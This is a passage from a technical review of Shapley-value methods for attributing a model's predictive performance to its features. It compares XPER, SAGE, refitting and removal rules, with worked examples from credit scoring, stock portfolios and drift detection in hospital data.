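This dependence also affects how the analyst has to withhold features. If the analyst replaces one borrower's features at a time and compares the new score with everyone else's real scores, the baseline ends up halfway between 0.5 and the actual AUC, because those real scores still carry information about who defaulted. In the simulation it would be about 0.64. To get a baseline of 0.5, the analyst has to withhold the features of both borrowers in each pair. Checking that the baseline is near 0.5 can catch this mistake in custom code.

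*Shapley value-based approaches to explain the robustness of classifiers in machine learning* (2022) also divides AUC into 0.5 plus a contribution from each feature, but does so by dividing the ROC curve point by point. This curve plots the proportion of positives that a classifier catches against the proportion of negatives it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging varies. A random classifier that wrongly flags 10% of the negatives also catches 10% of the positives. If the model catches 40% at that point, the features share the other 30 percentage points. Repeating the division along the whole curve gives each feature a band, whose area is the feature's contribution to AUC. This is useful when only part of the curve matters, for example when a fraud team can investigate only a few alerts a day.

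### Averaging outside or inside the loss

XPER averages after computing the score, whereas SAGE averages before computing it. The two versions of LossSHAP differ in the same way. Hué and colleagues name one earlier method that averages as XPER does, SFIMP (Casalicchio et al., 2019), but SFIMP handles only losses and only whole datasets.

The effect of this choice is easiest to see in a linear model with coefficients b_j and independent features, where all variables have mean zero. With only the features in S known, XPER's average squared error is

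$$\operatorname{Var}(y)-2\sum_{j\in S}b_j\operatorname{Cov}(y,x_j)+\sum_{\text{all }j}b_j^2\operatorname{Var}(x_j)$$

and SAGE's is

$$\operatorname{Var}(y)-2\sum_{j\in S}b_j\operatorname{Cov}(y,x_j)+\sum_{j\in S}b_j^2\operatorname{Var}(x_j)$$

The two differ only in the last sum. Under XPER a withheld feature still moves the prediction, at random, so the sum covers all the features. It is then the same for every coalition and drops out of the shares. Under SAGE a withheld feature stops moving the prediction, so the sum covers only the known features. Dividing by the variance of the outcome gives the shares of R-squared:

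$$\phi_j^{\text{XPER}}=\frac{2b_j\operatorname{Cov}(y,x_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)},\qquad \phi_j^{\text{SAGE}}=\phi_j^{\text{XPER}}-\frac{b_j^2\operatorname{Var}(x_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

In the running example's deployment data, both coefficients are 1, the covariances with the outcome are 1 and −1, and the outcome has variance 3:

| Method | Baseline | x₁ | x₂ | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
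| XPER | −2/3 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| SAGE | 0 | 1/3 | −1 | −2/3 |

Both rows are correct, but they measure different things. Replacing x₂ with random numbers would raise R-squared from −2/3 to 0, a gain of 2/3. Fixing x₂ at its mean would raise it to 1/3, a gain of 1. SAGE's share is more useful for deciding whether to switch x₂ off, since nobody would deliberately feed a deployed model random numbers. XPER's shares, however, add up to zero, which means that the deployed model does no better than it would with meaningless inputs.

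Hué and colleagues prefer their baseline because it has a clear meaning for any score. It works very well for AUC but is less intuitive for R-squared. Their regression on two features has a test R-squared of 0.5544, which divides into a baseline of −0.4761 and shares of 0.0948 and 0.9357. To show where the negative baseline comes from, they replace the fitted model's features with two irrelevant ones, and R-squared falls to −0.4538. The model's predictions still vary with these features, and they are worse than always predicting the mean.

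The shares in this example add up to 1.03, although the model explains only 55% of the variance. The paper therefore usually reports each share as a percentage of the total gain over the baseline, here about 9% and 91%. These percentages are easier to read, but they are undefined when the total gain is zero, as it is for the bad model in the running example.

XPER's formula for linear models also holds when the features are correlated. For a least-squares fit, it is exactly twice Hoffman's product rule, so it can also give a negative share to a feature that improves the fit. In the earlier example, where the two features had correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 with the outcome, the second feature's XPER share is −0.053. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* states that shares in a linear model are positive if the training and test data follow the same rule, except by chance for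 features with no true effect. The example contradicts this, because the second feature has a negative coefficient but a positive correlation with the outcome. A negative XPER share therefore does not prove that the relation between a feature and the outcome has changed.

### Individual values and their computation

Like LossSHAP's loss shares, XPER values can be calculated for each case and average to the values for the whole sample. Hué and colleagues report some for a linear regression with three features. One case has an outcome of 4.85 and a prediction of 4.74, so it contributes 0.9992 to R-squared, almost the maximum of 1. Its baseline is −1.07, and the features' shares are 1.88, −0.03 and 0.22. The second share is negative because that feature was below average and lowered the prediction, while the outcome was well above average.

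For every coalition, the exact estimator combines the kept features of each test case with the withheld features of every test case. With 300 test cases, this takes 90,000 predictions per coalition, or about 92 million in total for ten features. The exact estimator is recommended for fewer than ten features.

For larger models, they adapt Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which uses the same kind of weighted regression on sampled coalitions as SPVIM. They fit a separate regression for each case and set the number of sampled coalitions to 2,048 plus twice the number of features, a rule from the SHAP software.

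Hué and colleagues tested this rule on models with 7 to 20 features, using R-squared and 2,000 test cases. Average errors were between 2.9% and 5.7% of the true share. With 20 features, the rule sampled 2,088 of about a million coalitions, and the average error was 3.5%. The calculation took less than five minutes, whereas sampling half of all coalitions took over 100 minutes with only 15 features. These errors are small, but the test was easy because every feature had the same true share and the features did not interact in the model. In a real model, the same absolute error could be many times the share of a minor feature.

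### Credit scores for car loans

One application of XPER uses data on 7,440 borrowers with car loans from an international bank. The model predicts default from ten features and has a test AUC of 0.752, which is 0.252 above the baseline. The funding amount accounts for about 40% of that gain, or roughly 0.10 of AUC. In an output attribution of the same model, it accounts for 28% of the total mean absolute SHAP value.

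The figures of 40% and 28% show that the two attributions measure different things, but not that the model uses the funding amount unusually well. Some gap of this kind would appear even in a perfectly accurate model. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's share of R-squared grows with the square of its effect on the prediction, while its mean absolute SHAP value grows in proportion to the effect. If two normally distributed features have effects with standard deviations of 2 and 1, they have 67% and 33% of the total mean absolute SHAP value but 80% and 20% of the R-squared. AUC behaves in roughly the same way when effects are small.

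The study also uses the individual XPER values to improve the model. It groups borrowers for whom the features have similar effects on performance, then fits a separate model to each group. The test AUC rises from 0.752 to 0.912.

This would be a very large gain for a credit model, so it matters how the study assigned test borrowers to groups. An XPER value uses the borrower's true outcome, which a bank does not know when the borrower applies for a loan. The June 2023 version assigns test borrowers with a rule built on the training sample, but does not state whether that rule uses the test borrowers' outcomes.

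If it does, the gain could be an illusion. Suppose a feature x and an outcome y are independent fair coin flips, each coded as 1 or −1, and a model has fitted a little noise and predicts 0.1x. Under squared error, the XPER value of x for each case is 0.2xy, which is +0.2 when the flips match and −0.2 when they don't. Grouping the cases by this value therefore separates the matches from the mismatches. A separate model for each group then predicts y perfectly from x, even though the two are unrelated. But nobody can tell which group a new case belongs to without knowing y.

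Real differences between borrowers may well explain part of the gain, since a single model for everyone can miss them. A fair test would assign the test borrowers using only their features, before checking who defaulted. The study has since appeared in the journal *Management Science* as *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance*.

### The Sharpe ratio of a stock portfolio

XPER's way of handling AUC does not work well for the Sharpe ratio. Writing the ratio as an average over months would require fixing the standard deviation at its value for the full model, which is 3 in the two-month example. The extra predictor would then seem to raise the ratio from 0.67 to 1.67, when it actually lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.67.

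Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance*, avoid this by computing the whole score again for every coalition. They call the resulting shares the Shapley-based portfolio performance contribution. For each coalition the method works like this:

1. Forecast every stock's return from the predictors in the coalition, averaging the model's forecasts over values of the other predictors drawn from the training data.
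2. Choose the portfolio for each month from these forecasts, by the same rule as for the full model.
3. Work out what each month's portfolio would have earned.
4. Compute the Sharpe ratio, or any other score, from the whole series of returns.

The method averages the model's forecasts before computing the score, as in SAGE. A coalition with no predictors gives every stock the same forecast, which does not determine a portfolio, so the analyst has to choose a baseline. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use the whole stock market, reasoning that an investor with no information would hold it.

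They forecast US stock returns from 207 company characteristics, which they sort into 20 groups. Each month, a boosted-tree model trained on earlier data predicts which fifth of the market each stock will fall into. The portfolio buys the stocks the model places in the top fifth and bets against those in the bottom fifth. From 1973 to 2021, its Sharpe ratio was 1.80, compared with 0.47 for the market.

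Four groups supply 0.86 of the gain of 1.33: risk (such as a stock's past volatility), earnings, momentum (recent price trends) and seasonal momentum (patterns in returns by time of year). Here they are with two weaker groups. The returns and volatilities are annual:

| Group | Mean return (percentage points) | Volatility (percentage points) | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 4.82 | −0.16 | 0.35 |
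| Earnings | 2.50 | −0.29 | 0.20 |
| Seasonal momentum | 1.58 | −0.85 | 0.16 |
| Momentum | 4.50 | 2.34 | 0.15 |
| Trading volume | −0.70 | −1.18 | 0.02 |
| Ownership | −0.96 | −0.32 | −0.06 |

Momentum adds almost three times as much to the mean return as seasonal momentum does, but it also makes returns more volatile, so the two contribute about equally to the Sharpe ratio. Trading volume lowers the mean return but slightly raises the Sharpe ratio. An analyst who divided only the monthly returns would rank these groups quite differently.

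The choice of baseline affects the small shares. A group of predictors that added only noise would, whenever it joined first, replace the market portfolio with random bets and lose the market's Sharpe ratio of 0.47. With 20 groups, this happens in one order out of 20, so this alone would give the group a share of about −0.02. The −0.06 for ownership is therefore weaker evidence of harm than it looks. Ownership's shares of alpha, the return that known risk factors don't explain, avoid this problem because the market's alpha is zero. They are −0.09 and −0.01 percentage points under two sets of risk factors, out of totals of 19.45 and 16.29.

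The portfolio performed much worse after 2002. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.38 from 1973 to 2002, when the market's was 0.30, but only 0.95 from 2003 to 2021, when the market's was 0.77. The contribution of risk fell from 0.60 to 0.04, and that of momentum from 0.27 to −0.08. In rolling five-year windows, both groups often had large negative shares after the early 2000s. One explanation considered in the paper is that investors had read the academic studies of these patterns and traded on them until they disappeared.

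But some of the detail is probably noise. If monthly returns are independent, an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1 has a standard error of roughly 0.23 over 19 years and 0.46 over five. The whole gain after 2002 is only 0.18, and 11 of the 20 groups have negative shares of it. The collapse in the contribution of risk is large enough to take seriously, but momentum's contribution of −0.08 is not. Momentum also contributed positively to both versions of alpha in the same 19 years, by 1.03 and 1.85 percentage points, so whether it was harmful in this period depends on the score.

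Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, which switches off one group at a time in the full model and records the fall in alpha. For the version with a total of 19.45, the contributions added up to 27.68, and five groups had the opposite sign from their Shapley share. They take this as a reason to prefer Shapley values. The other method is still useful to an investor deciding whether to drop a group, because it measures what that group contributes when the other 19 are present.

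The Shapley calculation needed about 176 trillion model evaluations and 580 core-months of computing, even though it used only 100 orders of the groups and averaged over a tenth of the training data. Using 1% of the training data gave similar results, which suggests that most of this computing was unnecessary. Nearly all the computing goes into the forecasts for each coalition, which do not depend on the score. Once these forecasts are stored, any other measure of the portfolio's performance can be divided almost instantly.

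## How the loss, the removal rule and the test data change the answer

Anyone who divides a model's performance among its features has to choose a loss, a rule for removing features, the data to score, and whether to refit the model. Changing any one of these alone can reorder the features or reverse the sign of a feature's share.

### One large error or many small ones

Suppose a test set has 100 cases. Without feature A, the model makes an error of 10 in one case. Without feature B, it makes an error of 0.5 in each of the other 99. With both features it makes no errors. The two features affect different cases, so each feature's share of an average loss is the loss it removes, whichever feature is added first.

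| Loss | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Proportion of cases with an error of 1 or more | 0.01 | 0 |

A is four times as important as B under squared error but only a fifth as important under absolute error. When the loss is the error raised to a power, A is more important than B if the power is above about 1.53. If errors below 1 are tolerable, B has no importance.

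Two losses that always rank models in the same order can still divide performance differently. The root mean squared error is the square root of the mean squared error, but A gets 80% of the improvement in the mean squared error and 72% of the improvement in its root. The square root is applied to the error of the whole sample, so the order in which the features join now matters.

It makes sense to divide the loss that measures the failure someone noticed. If a power company pays a penalty whenever its demand forecast misses by more than a set amount, it should divide the number of such misses. If a shop complains that its orders are always slightly off, it is better to divide the absolute error.

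Dividing the wrong score can completely hide the harm a feature does. Suppose a lender's model adds an effect of the central bank's interest rate to every applicant's log-odds of default, and the rate rises to a level that never occurred in the training data. If all the predicted probabilities go up but actual defaults don't, the log loss gets much worse, and the interest rate can get a large negative share of it. But the interest rate's share of AUC is zero, because moving every applicant's log-odds by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. Dividing AUC therefore wouldn't help the lender find out why it was refusing too many applicants.

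### Blame for a feature the model never uses

The removal rule has made little difference in the running example because the features are independent. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, with independent features, even setting withheld features to their averages gives the same values, as long as the model only adds and multiplies different features.

When features are correlated, the removal rule can change how much credit each one gets. Suppose a model's prediction is x₁ and the outcome is x₁ plus noise. A second feature, x₂, has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, but the model never uses it. All the variances are 1. Under marginal removal, knowing x₂ alone leaves the prediction at its average, so x₂ gets no credit. Under conditional removal, x₂ helps the analyst guess x₁ and therefore the prediction, so it gets 40.5% of the credit, the same as the proxy got from refitting.

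Conditional removal spreads blame in the same way. Suppose the effect of x₁ reverses, so that the outcome is −x₁ plus noise and the model's average squared error rises to 5, compared with 2 for predicting the average. Marginal removal assigns the whole difference of −3 to x₁, while conditional removal assigns about −1.8 to x₁ and about −1.2 to x₂. An engineer who responded by checking the data pipeline for x₂ would be wasting time, because changing x₂ can't change this model's predictions.

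### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither removal rule is better in general. Marginal removal is true to the model because it gives credit only to features the model uses. Conditional removal is true to the data because it reflects the correlations between features. The researchers tested both rules on attributions of the model's output.

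To represent the first aim, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their averages one after another, and recorded how quickly the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much faster when the Shapley values were computed with marginal removal. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change in log-odds from moving that feature away from its average. Ranking by that value therefore already orders the features by how much setting each one to its average lowers the log-odds of default.

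For the second aim, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a kind of regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional removal ranked more of the 40 true genes near the top, since it also credits genes that the lasso dropped. When they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which keeps more of each correlated group, marginal removal also spread credit across correlated genes. Changing the model can therefore have some of the same effect as changing the removal rule.

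They also give a reason to use conditional removal in audits. Their linear model of mortality, tested on health survey data from 25,535 people, left out body mass index. Body mass index still received some importance under conditional removal, because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference. An auditor could use the same effect to detect that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers excluded, although simple correlations could reveal this too.

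Researchers disagree about whether such credit is a mistake, a dispute that *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the indirect influence debate. Some want a method that detects influence through other features, while others find it paradoxical to credit an input that cannot change the output. Gnasso, who works with conditional removal, accepts that the choice is unsettled and treats the two rules as measuring different quantities.

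Being true to the model seems clearly right for explaining a deployed model's errors. Once outcomes are available, refitting is a more direct way to be true to the data than conditional removal, which matches refitting only when the model is nearly optimal. When the effect of x₁ reversed, conditional removal was true to neither the model nor the data. It attributed some of the error to x₂, which the model ignores, and gave a negative share to information that a new model could use.

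Researchers often confuse the two aims in practice. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, found 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, a similar method, and 42% of them drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. In simulations, SHAP values often had the opposite sign to a feature's true effect, even when the features were independent and the true relation was linear. One reason is that a feature with a positive effect gets a negative SHAP value whenever it is below average.

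### Implausible inputs

The main objection to marginal removal is that it feeds the model combinations of values that hardly ever occur. If x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, they differ by more than 1.34 in about one real case in 370. After marginal removal replaces one of them with a random draw, they differ by that much in about a third of cases. The training data may contain nothing similar, so the shares may depend on predictions that are extrapolations.

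An extreme example shows how much. Let x₂ be an exact copy of x₁, and let the outcome be x₁ plus noise. Here are three models that make identical predictions on every real case:

| Model | Marginal removal (x₁, x₂) | Conditional removal (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 3, −2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The shares are reductions in average squared error. All three models are optimal, but marginal removal gives x₂ a share of −2 in the third. So when features are strongly correlated, a negative share under marginal removal does not prove that something is wrong. The −2 is still a useful warning, because the third model would fail badly if the two features were no longer strongly correlated.

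An attacker can also exploit these inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates on real cases but not on the unrealistic ones that explanation software generates, so the software's explanation makes the model look harmless.

Independent sampling, which draws every withheld feature separately, makes the combinations even less realistic. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless reports that analysts rated explanations based on it the clearest. Those ratings are useful when presenting results, but they are poor evidence that the shares are right.

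Conditional removal avoids implausible inputs at the price of a second estimation problem, since the analyst has to know how the withheld features depend on the known ones for every coalition. Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, reduce this to training one extra neural network. They use three copies of the data:

- In one copy all the features are visible, and the network learns to reproduce the original model's prediction.
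- In another copy all the features are hidden behind fixed mask values, and the network learns to return the average prediction.
- In the remaining copy each feature is hidden with probability 1/2, and the network again tries to match the original prediction.

The extra network minimises squared error, so its best output for a partly hidden input is the model's average prediction given the visible features, which is what conditional removal requires. Richman and Wüthrich demonstrate this on French car insurance data with 678,007 records, and also use the network to divide the model's loss on new data. However, any error in the network carries over into the shares, and the network is hard to check on coalitions for which real data are scarce.

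### Ways of choosing a removal rule

Knowing the causal relationships between features can settle the choice between marginal and conditional removal. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces "given that x₁ has this value" with "if someone set x₁ to this value". When two features are correlated only because they share a common cause, setting one doesn't change the other, so the result is the same as under marginal removal. When each feature affects the other, the result is the same as under conditional removal.

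Asymmetric Shapley values keep the removal rule but allow only coalitions that respect the known causal structure, so causes enter before their effects. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies this method to data with very many features.

Recall the crop whose yield depends on soil moisture, with either rainfall or a moisture sensor as a second feature that has a correlation of 0.9 with moisture. Suppose the model uses moisture alone and predicts yield correctly apart from noise. Applied to the average squared error, the methods give these shares of the improvement to the second feature:

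| Method | Rainfall | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional removal | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Causal Shapley values | 40.5% | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values with conditional removal | 81% | 0 |

Both causal methods distinguish the rain from the sensor, which refitting could not do. The asymmetric version gives rain 81%, which is arguably the right share. But the analyst has to supply the direction of causation. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the sensor reading affects the soil would give the sensor 81%, and could not detect the mistake from the correlations.

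*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a decomposition that unifies marginal and conditional removal, to show how much of a feature's attribution comes from the model and how much from dependence between features. A simpler version is to report each feature's share under both removal rules. If x₂ has 0% under marginal removal and 40.5% under conditional removal, all of that credit comes from its correlation with x₁.

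*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) argues that the choice of value function matters far more than the axioms. It recommends a new kind of value function based on oblique projections, a way of averaging that accounts for correlation without mixing the features' effects. Its example is the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, whose features are standard normal with correlation ρ. If ρ is 0.9, x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1, conditional removal gives x₁ an output share of 4.35 and x₂ a share of −0.25. The negative share is hard to reconcile with the formula, because both terms containing x₂ are positive at these values. The new method gives x₁ a share of 3 and x₂ a share of 2.

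This is an improvement over conditional removal, but marginal removal gives 2.55 and 1.55, which differ from the new shares only because they are measured from a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0. The case for the new method would be stronger with an example where it also beats marginal removal. The claim about value functions also needs qualification, because Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a different division rule, proportional marginal effects, that gives an unused correlated feature exactly zero. The Shapley formula credits that feature when it uses the same conditional value function.

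Treating strongly correlated features as one player is a simpler remedy that works in most cases. In the table of exact copies, the group of x₁ and x₂ gets a share of 1 for all three models under either removal rule. The analyst loses the split within the group, but that split was an artefact of the removal rule. For features that are only mildly correlated, marginal removal is a reasonable default when the aim is to explain one model's failure.

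### Training data, test data and background rows

Comparing shares on training and test data can show which features a model has overfitted. Suppose a useless feature x₃ has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the other features, but by chance has a covariance of 0.2 with the outcome in a small training set. A least-squares fit then gives it a coefficient of 0.2. On the training data, x₃ reduces the average squared error by 0.04. On new data, its covariance with the outcome is zero, so it increases the error by 0.04. Its mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.16 on both datasets.

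A share that is positive in training and negative in testing therefore indicates that the model has learned noise from that feature. XPER, which averages after computing the loss, gives x₃ 0.08 in training and 0 in testing, so it shows that the benefit has disappeared but doesn't show that the feature now does harm. *LLpowershap* (2024) reports a similar pattern for classifiers, with noise features having lower loss-based Shapley values on test data than on training data. Its feature selection method therefore calculates the values on unseen data.

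*Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* compares attributions on training and test data in two simulations, each with 5,000 samples of 700 training and 300 test cases. Three features have equal true effects on a yes-or-no outcome. In the first, decision trees must grow at least six levels deep, far too deep for three features. AUC is much lower on the test data than on the training data, but each feature's percentage of the gain over the baseline stays about the same. The paper concludes that a fall in performance with stable percentages indicates bad model settings rather than a problem with one feature.

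In the other simulation the trees are shallower, but the variance of x₁ rises from 1.3 in the training data to 3 in the test data. AUC falls again, but this time the percentage for x₁ goes up and the other two go down. The paper calls this overfitting too, although it is better described as a change in the data.

It is safer to compare the shares themselves than their percentages. If the gain over the baseline halves and the percentages stay the same, every feature has lost half of its contribution. Percentages also have to add up to 100, so a rise for x₁ forces a fall elsewhere. Someone looking for the features whose percentages had dropped would suspect x₂ and x₃, the two that had not changed. Neither simulation tests the most interesting case, a useless feature like x₃ that the model has overfitted.

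The background rows, which supply replacement values for withheld features, matter as much as the scored cases. Go back to the validation data of the running example, where y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, and suppose that in deployment a faulty instrument adds 3 to every recorded value of x₂. The model's average squared error rises from 1 to 10. The shares below are reductions in that error:

| Source of background rows | Baseline loss | x₁ | x₂ | Final loss |
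|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 3 | 1 | −8 | 10 |
| Deployment | 12 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

If the background rows come from the validation data, the Shapley values attribute the drop in performance to x₂. If they come from deployment, the replacement values contain the same fault, so the drop appears in the baseline instead and x₂ looks as useful as before. Both calculations are correct, but only the first shows what went wrong since validation. Software that takes its background rows from the data it is scoring will produce the second.

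### Five attributions of the same failure

In the running example's original deployment data, y = x₁ − x₂ + noise, while the model is still x₁ + x₂. The removal rule doesn't affect the results here, so the differences below come from the quantity each method divides and how it treats the model.

| Method | Quantity divided | x₁ | x₂ | x₂ at validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | Predictions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
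| Shapley effects | Variance of the predictions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refitting | Best achievable R-squared, 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| SAGE | Actual R-squared of −2/3, from a baseline of 0 | 1/3 | −1 | 1/3 |
| XPER | Actual R-squared of −2/3, from a baseline of −2/3 | 2/3 | −2/3 | 2/3 |

The reversal changes only the SAGE and XPER attributions, because only these methods use both the existing model and the new outcomes. Refitting uses the new outcomes but replaces the model.

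*Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* objects to refitting for another reason, omitted variable bias. When a model is fitted without some of the features, the coefficients of the remaining features can absorb the effects of the missing ones, and the paper argues that this makes the shares unreliable. This would be a serious problem for estimating causal effects, but it is not a defect in prediction, because a model that lacks the causal feature should get as much as it can from a proxy.

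### Reading refit and fixed shares together

Refitting and SAGE are more informative together than separately, because the gap between what a feature could contribute and what it does contribute points to the remedy. In R-squared, the combinations look like this:

| Refit share | Fixed share | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | x₁ in deployment | The model uses the information well |
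| 1/3 | −1 | x₂ in deployment | The model misuses useful information |
| 1/3 | 0 | x₂ at validation, if the model is only x₁ | The model leaves useful information unused |
| 0 | −1/2 | x₂, if y = x₁ + noise and the model is x₁ + x₂ | The model treats noise as information |

A feature can have a negative share because the model misuses its information, in which case the remedy is to retrain with the feature, or because the feature is noise and should be dropped. A fixed-model attribution alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. It also doesn't reveal information that the model leaves unused, as in the earlier example f = x₁.

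A feature with a positive refit share and a fixed share of zero may not improve the model if added. When the model uses only the cause, the proxy from earlier gets 40.5% of the achievable R-squared from refitting and nothing from the fixed model, yet adding it would not help. Whether a feature would help can be checked with conditional importance, which *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* defines as the gain from adding a feature after all the others. It is zero for the proxy and 1/3 for the x₂ that the simple model leaves out.

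The comparison works only if both attributions use the same data, score and baseline. XPER's share of 2/3 for x₁ in deployment is twice the refit share because XPER uses a lower baseline, not because the model gets more from x₁ than any model could. Conditional removal also distorts the comparison, because it makes information the model doesn't use look used. Marginal removal, with strongly correlated features grouped together, is the best choice here.

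The refitted models also need enough labelled cases from deployment. Soon after a change there may be only a few dozen, so a refit share near zero could simply mean that the refitted models had too little data.

### What to report

So many choices affect the shares that a bare list of them means very little. The survey by Sarpong and Commey ends with a checklist of ten things that a study should state:

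1. The model, how it was trained, and the quantity to be divided.
2. What counts as a feature, any grouping, and whether the results keep their signs.
3. The baseline or the distribution of replacement values.
4. The value function, including the removal rule.
5. How the analyst chose the coalitions.
6. Which axioms the method satisfies.
7. The number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty.
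8. The results of sanity checks.
9. A measure of how faithful or stable the shares are.
10. The known ways in which the method can fail in this setting.

Sarpong and Commey propose this list for attributions of single cases, and it is not an agreed standard. The first item allows the quantity being divided to be a loss, so most of the list also applies to performance. When two analyses disagree, they suggest checking that both divide the same quantity among the same features, then comparing removal rules and baselines, then ruling out sampling error, and treating the disagreement as real only after these checks.

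A report of a performance attribution should state which data supplied the outcomes, the period they cover and the number of labelled cases. Its confidence intervals should reflect that number as well as the sampling of coalitions. It should state whether the analyst refitted the model and whether they averaged before or after computing the loss. It should also give the baseline and final performance, so that readers can check that the attributions add up to the difference. Finally, it should explain the sign, because a positive value in *LLpowershap* means that a feature increases the loss, while in SAGE it means that the feature reduces it.

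Sanity checks need adapting too. Shuffling the test outcomes brings every XPER share to about zero, but SAGE gives each feature in the running example a share of −1 in squared error. The −1 is correct, not a software fault, because predictions that vary without tracking the outcomes have a larger squared error than a constant prediction.

An adequate report for the running example could be short. It would state that the analyst used SAGE, with marginal removal and background rows from the validation data, to divide the average squared error of the unchanged model x₁ + x₂ on 10,000 deployment cases between the two features. It would add that the error rose from 3 at baseline to 5, with x₁ lowering it by 1 ± 0.08 and x₂ raising it by 3 ± 0.09. It would also state that refitting on the same cases gave both features equal positive shares, so the new model should keep x₂.

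## Tracing a fall in performance to its source

In the running example, R-squared falls from 2/3 at validation to −2/3 in deployment. The simplest way to explain a fall like this is to compute each feature's share on the old data and on the new data, then subtract. With SAGE, the share of x₁ is 1/3 both times, while the share of x₂ goes from 1/3 to −1, so the whole fall of 4/3 is attributed to x₂. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for their portfolio before and after 2002.

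### When the baseline moves too

The shares add up to the model's performance minus the baseline, so a change in performance has two parts:

$$\Delta\,\text{performance}=\Delta\,\text{baseline}+\sum_i\Delta\phi_i$$

In the running example the baseline R-squared is 0 in both periods. Now suppose that x₂ keeps its effect, but every outcome in deployment is 2 higher than before, so y = x₁ + x₂ + 2 + noise. The average squared error is 5 and R-squared is −2/3, exactly as when x₂ reverses. But the loss is 7 with no features, 6 with either one and 5 with both, so each feature still helps as much as it did at validation:

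| Data | Baseline R-squared | x₁ | x₂ | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Deployment, x₂ reversed | 0 | 1/3 | −1 | −2/3 |
| Deployment, all outcomes 2 higher | −4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |

Adding 2 to every prediction fixes the problem in the last row. An analyst who compared only the features' shares would miss it, so it is important to report the change in the baseline too.

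A change in the baseline can also offset a change in a share. If the variance of x₂ doubles while the original relation holds, the average squared error stays at 1, but the baseline loss rises from 3 to 4 and the share of x₂ rises from 1 to 2. Shares of R-squared are more confusing to compare, since the share of x₁ falls from 1/3 to 1/4 only because the outcomes vary more. It is better to subtract shares of the loss, using the same background rows from the validation data for both periods.

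Both sets of shares also contain sampling error. With 100 labelled cases from each period, the change of −4 in x₂'s share of the loss has a standard error of about 0.55, so the reversal would be obvious but a change of 0.5 would not.

The subtraction only works with shares of performance. *DriftGuard* (2026), a framework for monitoring supply-chain forecasts, subtracts old SHAP values from new ones and treats a large increase as a cause of the extra error. But its formula uses the model's output as the value function, so in the running example both differences would be zero, although the error has grown fivefold.

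### Corrupted features in bank marketing data

Covert and colleagues tested the comparison on faults they had created. Their model predicts whether a Portuguese bank's telemarketing calls will succeed. They made three faulty versions of the test set, which has 4,521 cases. In one they added 1 to the month, and in the other two they gave the length of the call in seconds or in hours instead of minutes. The model was less accurate on all three than on the original.

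They then compared the SAGE values on each faulty test set with those on clean validation data. The value for month was much lower after the shift, and the value for call duration also changed visibly after its unit was changed.

The month shift is the more interesting fault because nearly every shifted value is still a plausible month, whereas a five-minute call with a recorded length of 300 is easy to notice without Shapley values. The test was fairly easy, since only one feature was wrong at a time and thousands of outcomes were available. It shows that SAGE can meet a reasonable minimum requirement, which is to locate a large, isolated fault.

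### Three faults in a hospital's data

Lundberg and colleagues ran a more realistic test on 147,000 procedures performed at two large hospitals between June 2012 and May 2016. Their boosted-tree model predicts how long a patient will spend in the operating room, a prediction that would help with scheduling. It has 2,185 features, including diagnosis codes, the type of procedure, the room and the words in free-text notes.

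They trained the model on the first year of data and ran it on the next three years as if it were in use. They plotted the overall squared error over time, smoothed over the nearest 1,000 procedures, and the LossSHAP shares of individual features. In these plots, a positive share means the feature raises the error.

The overall error rose when the training year ended, as expected on unseen data. It then had short spikes that were hard to tell from random variation. The plots for single features showed three problems, one of which the researchers had introduced deliberately.

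For the planted fault, they swapped the labels of rooms 6 and 13 two-thirds of the way through the data. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the room 6 feature's share clearly changed from negative to positive at that point, which meant the feature had gone from improving the model's performance to harming it.

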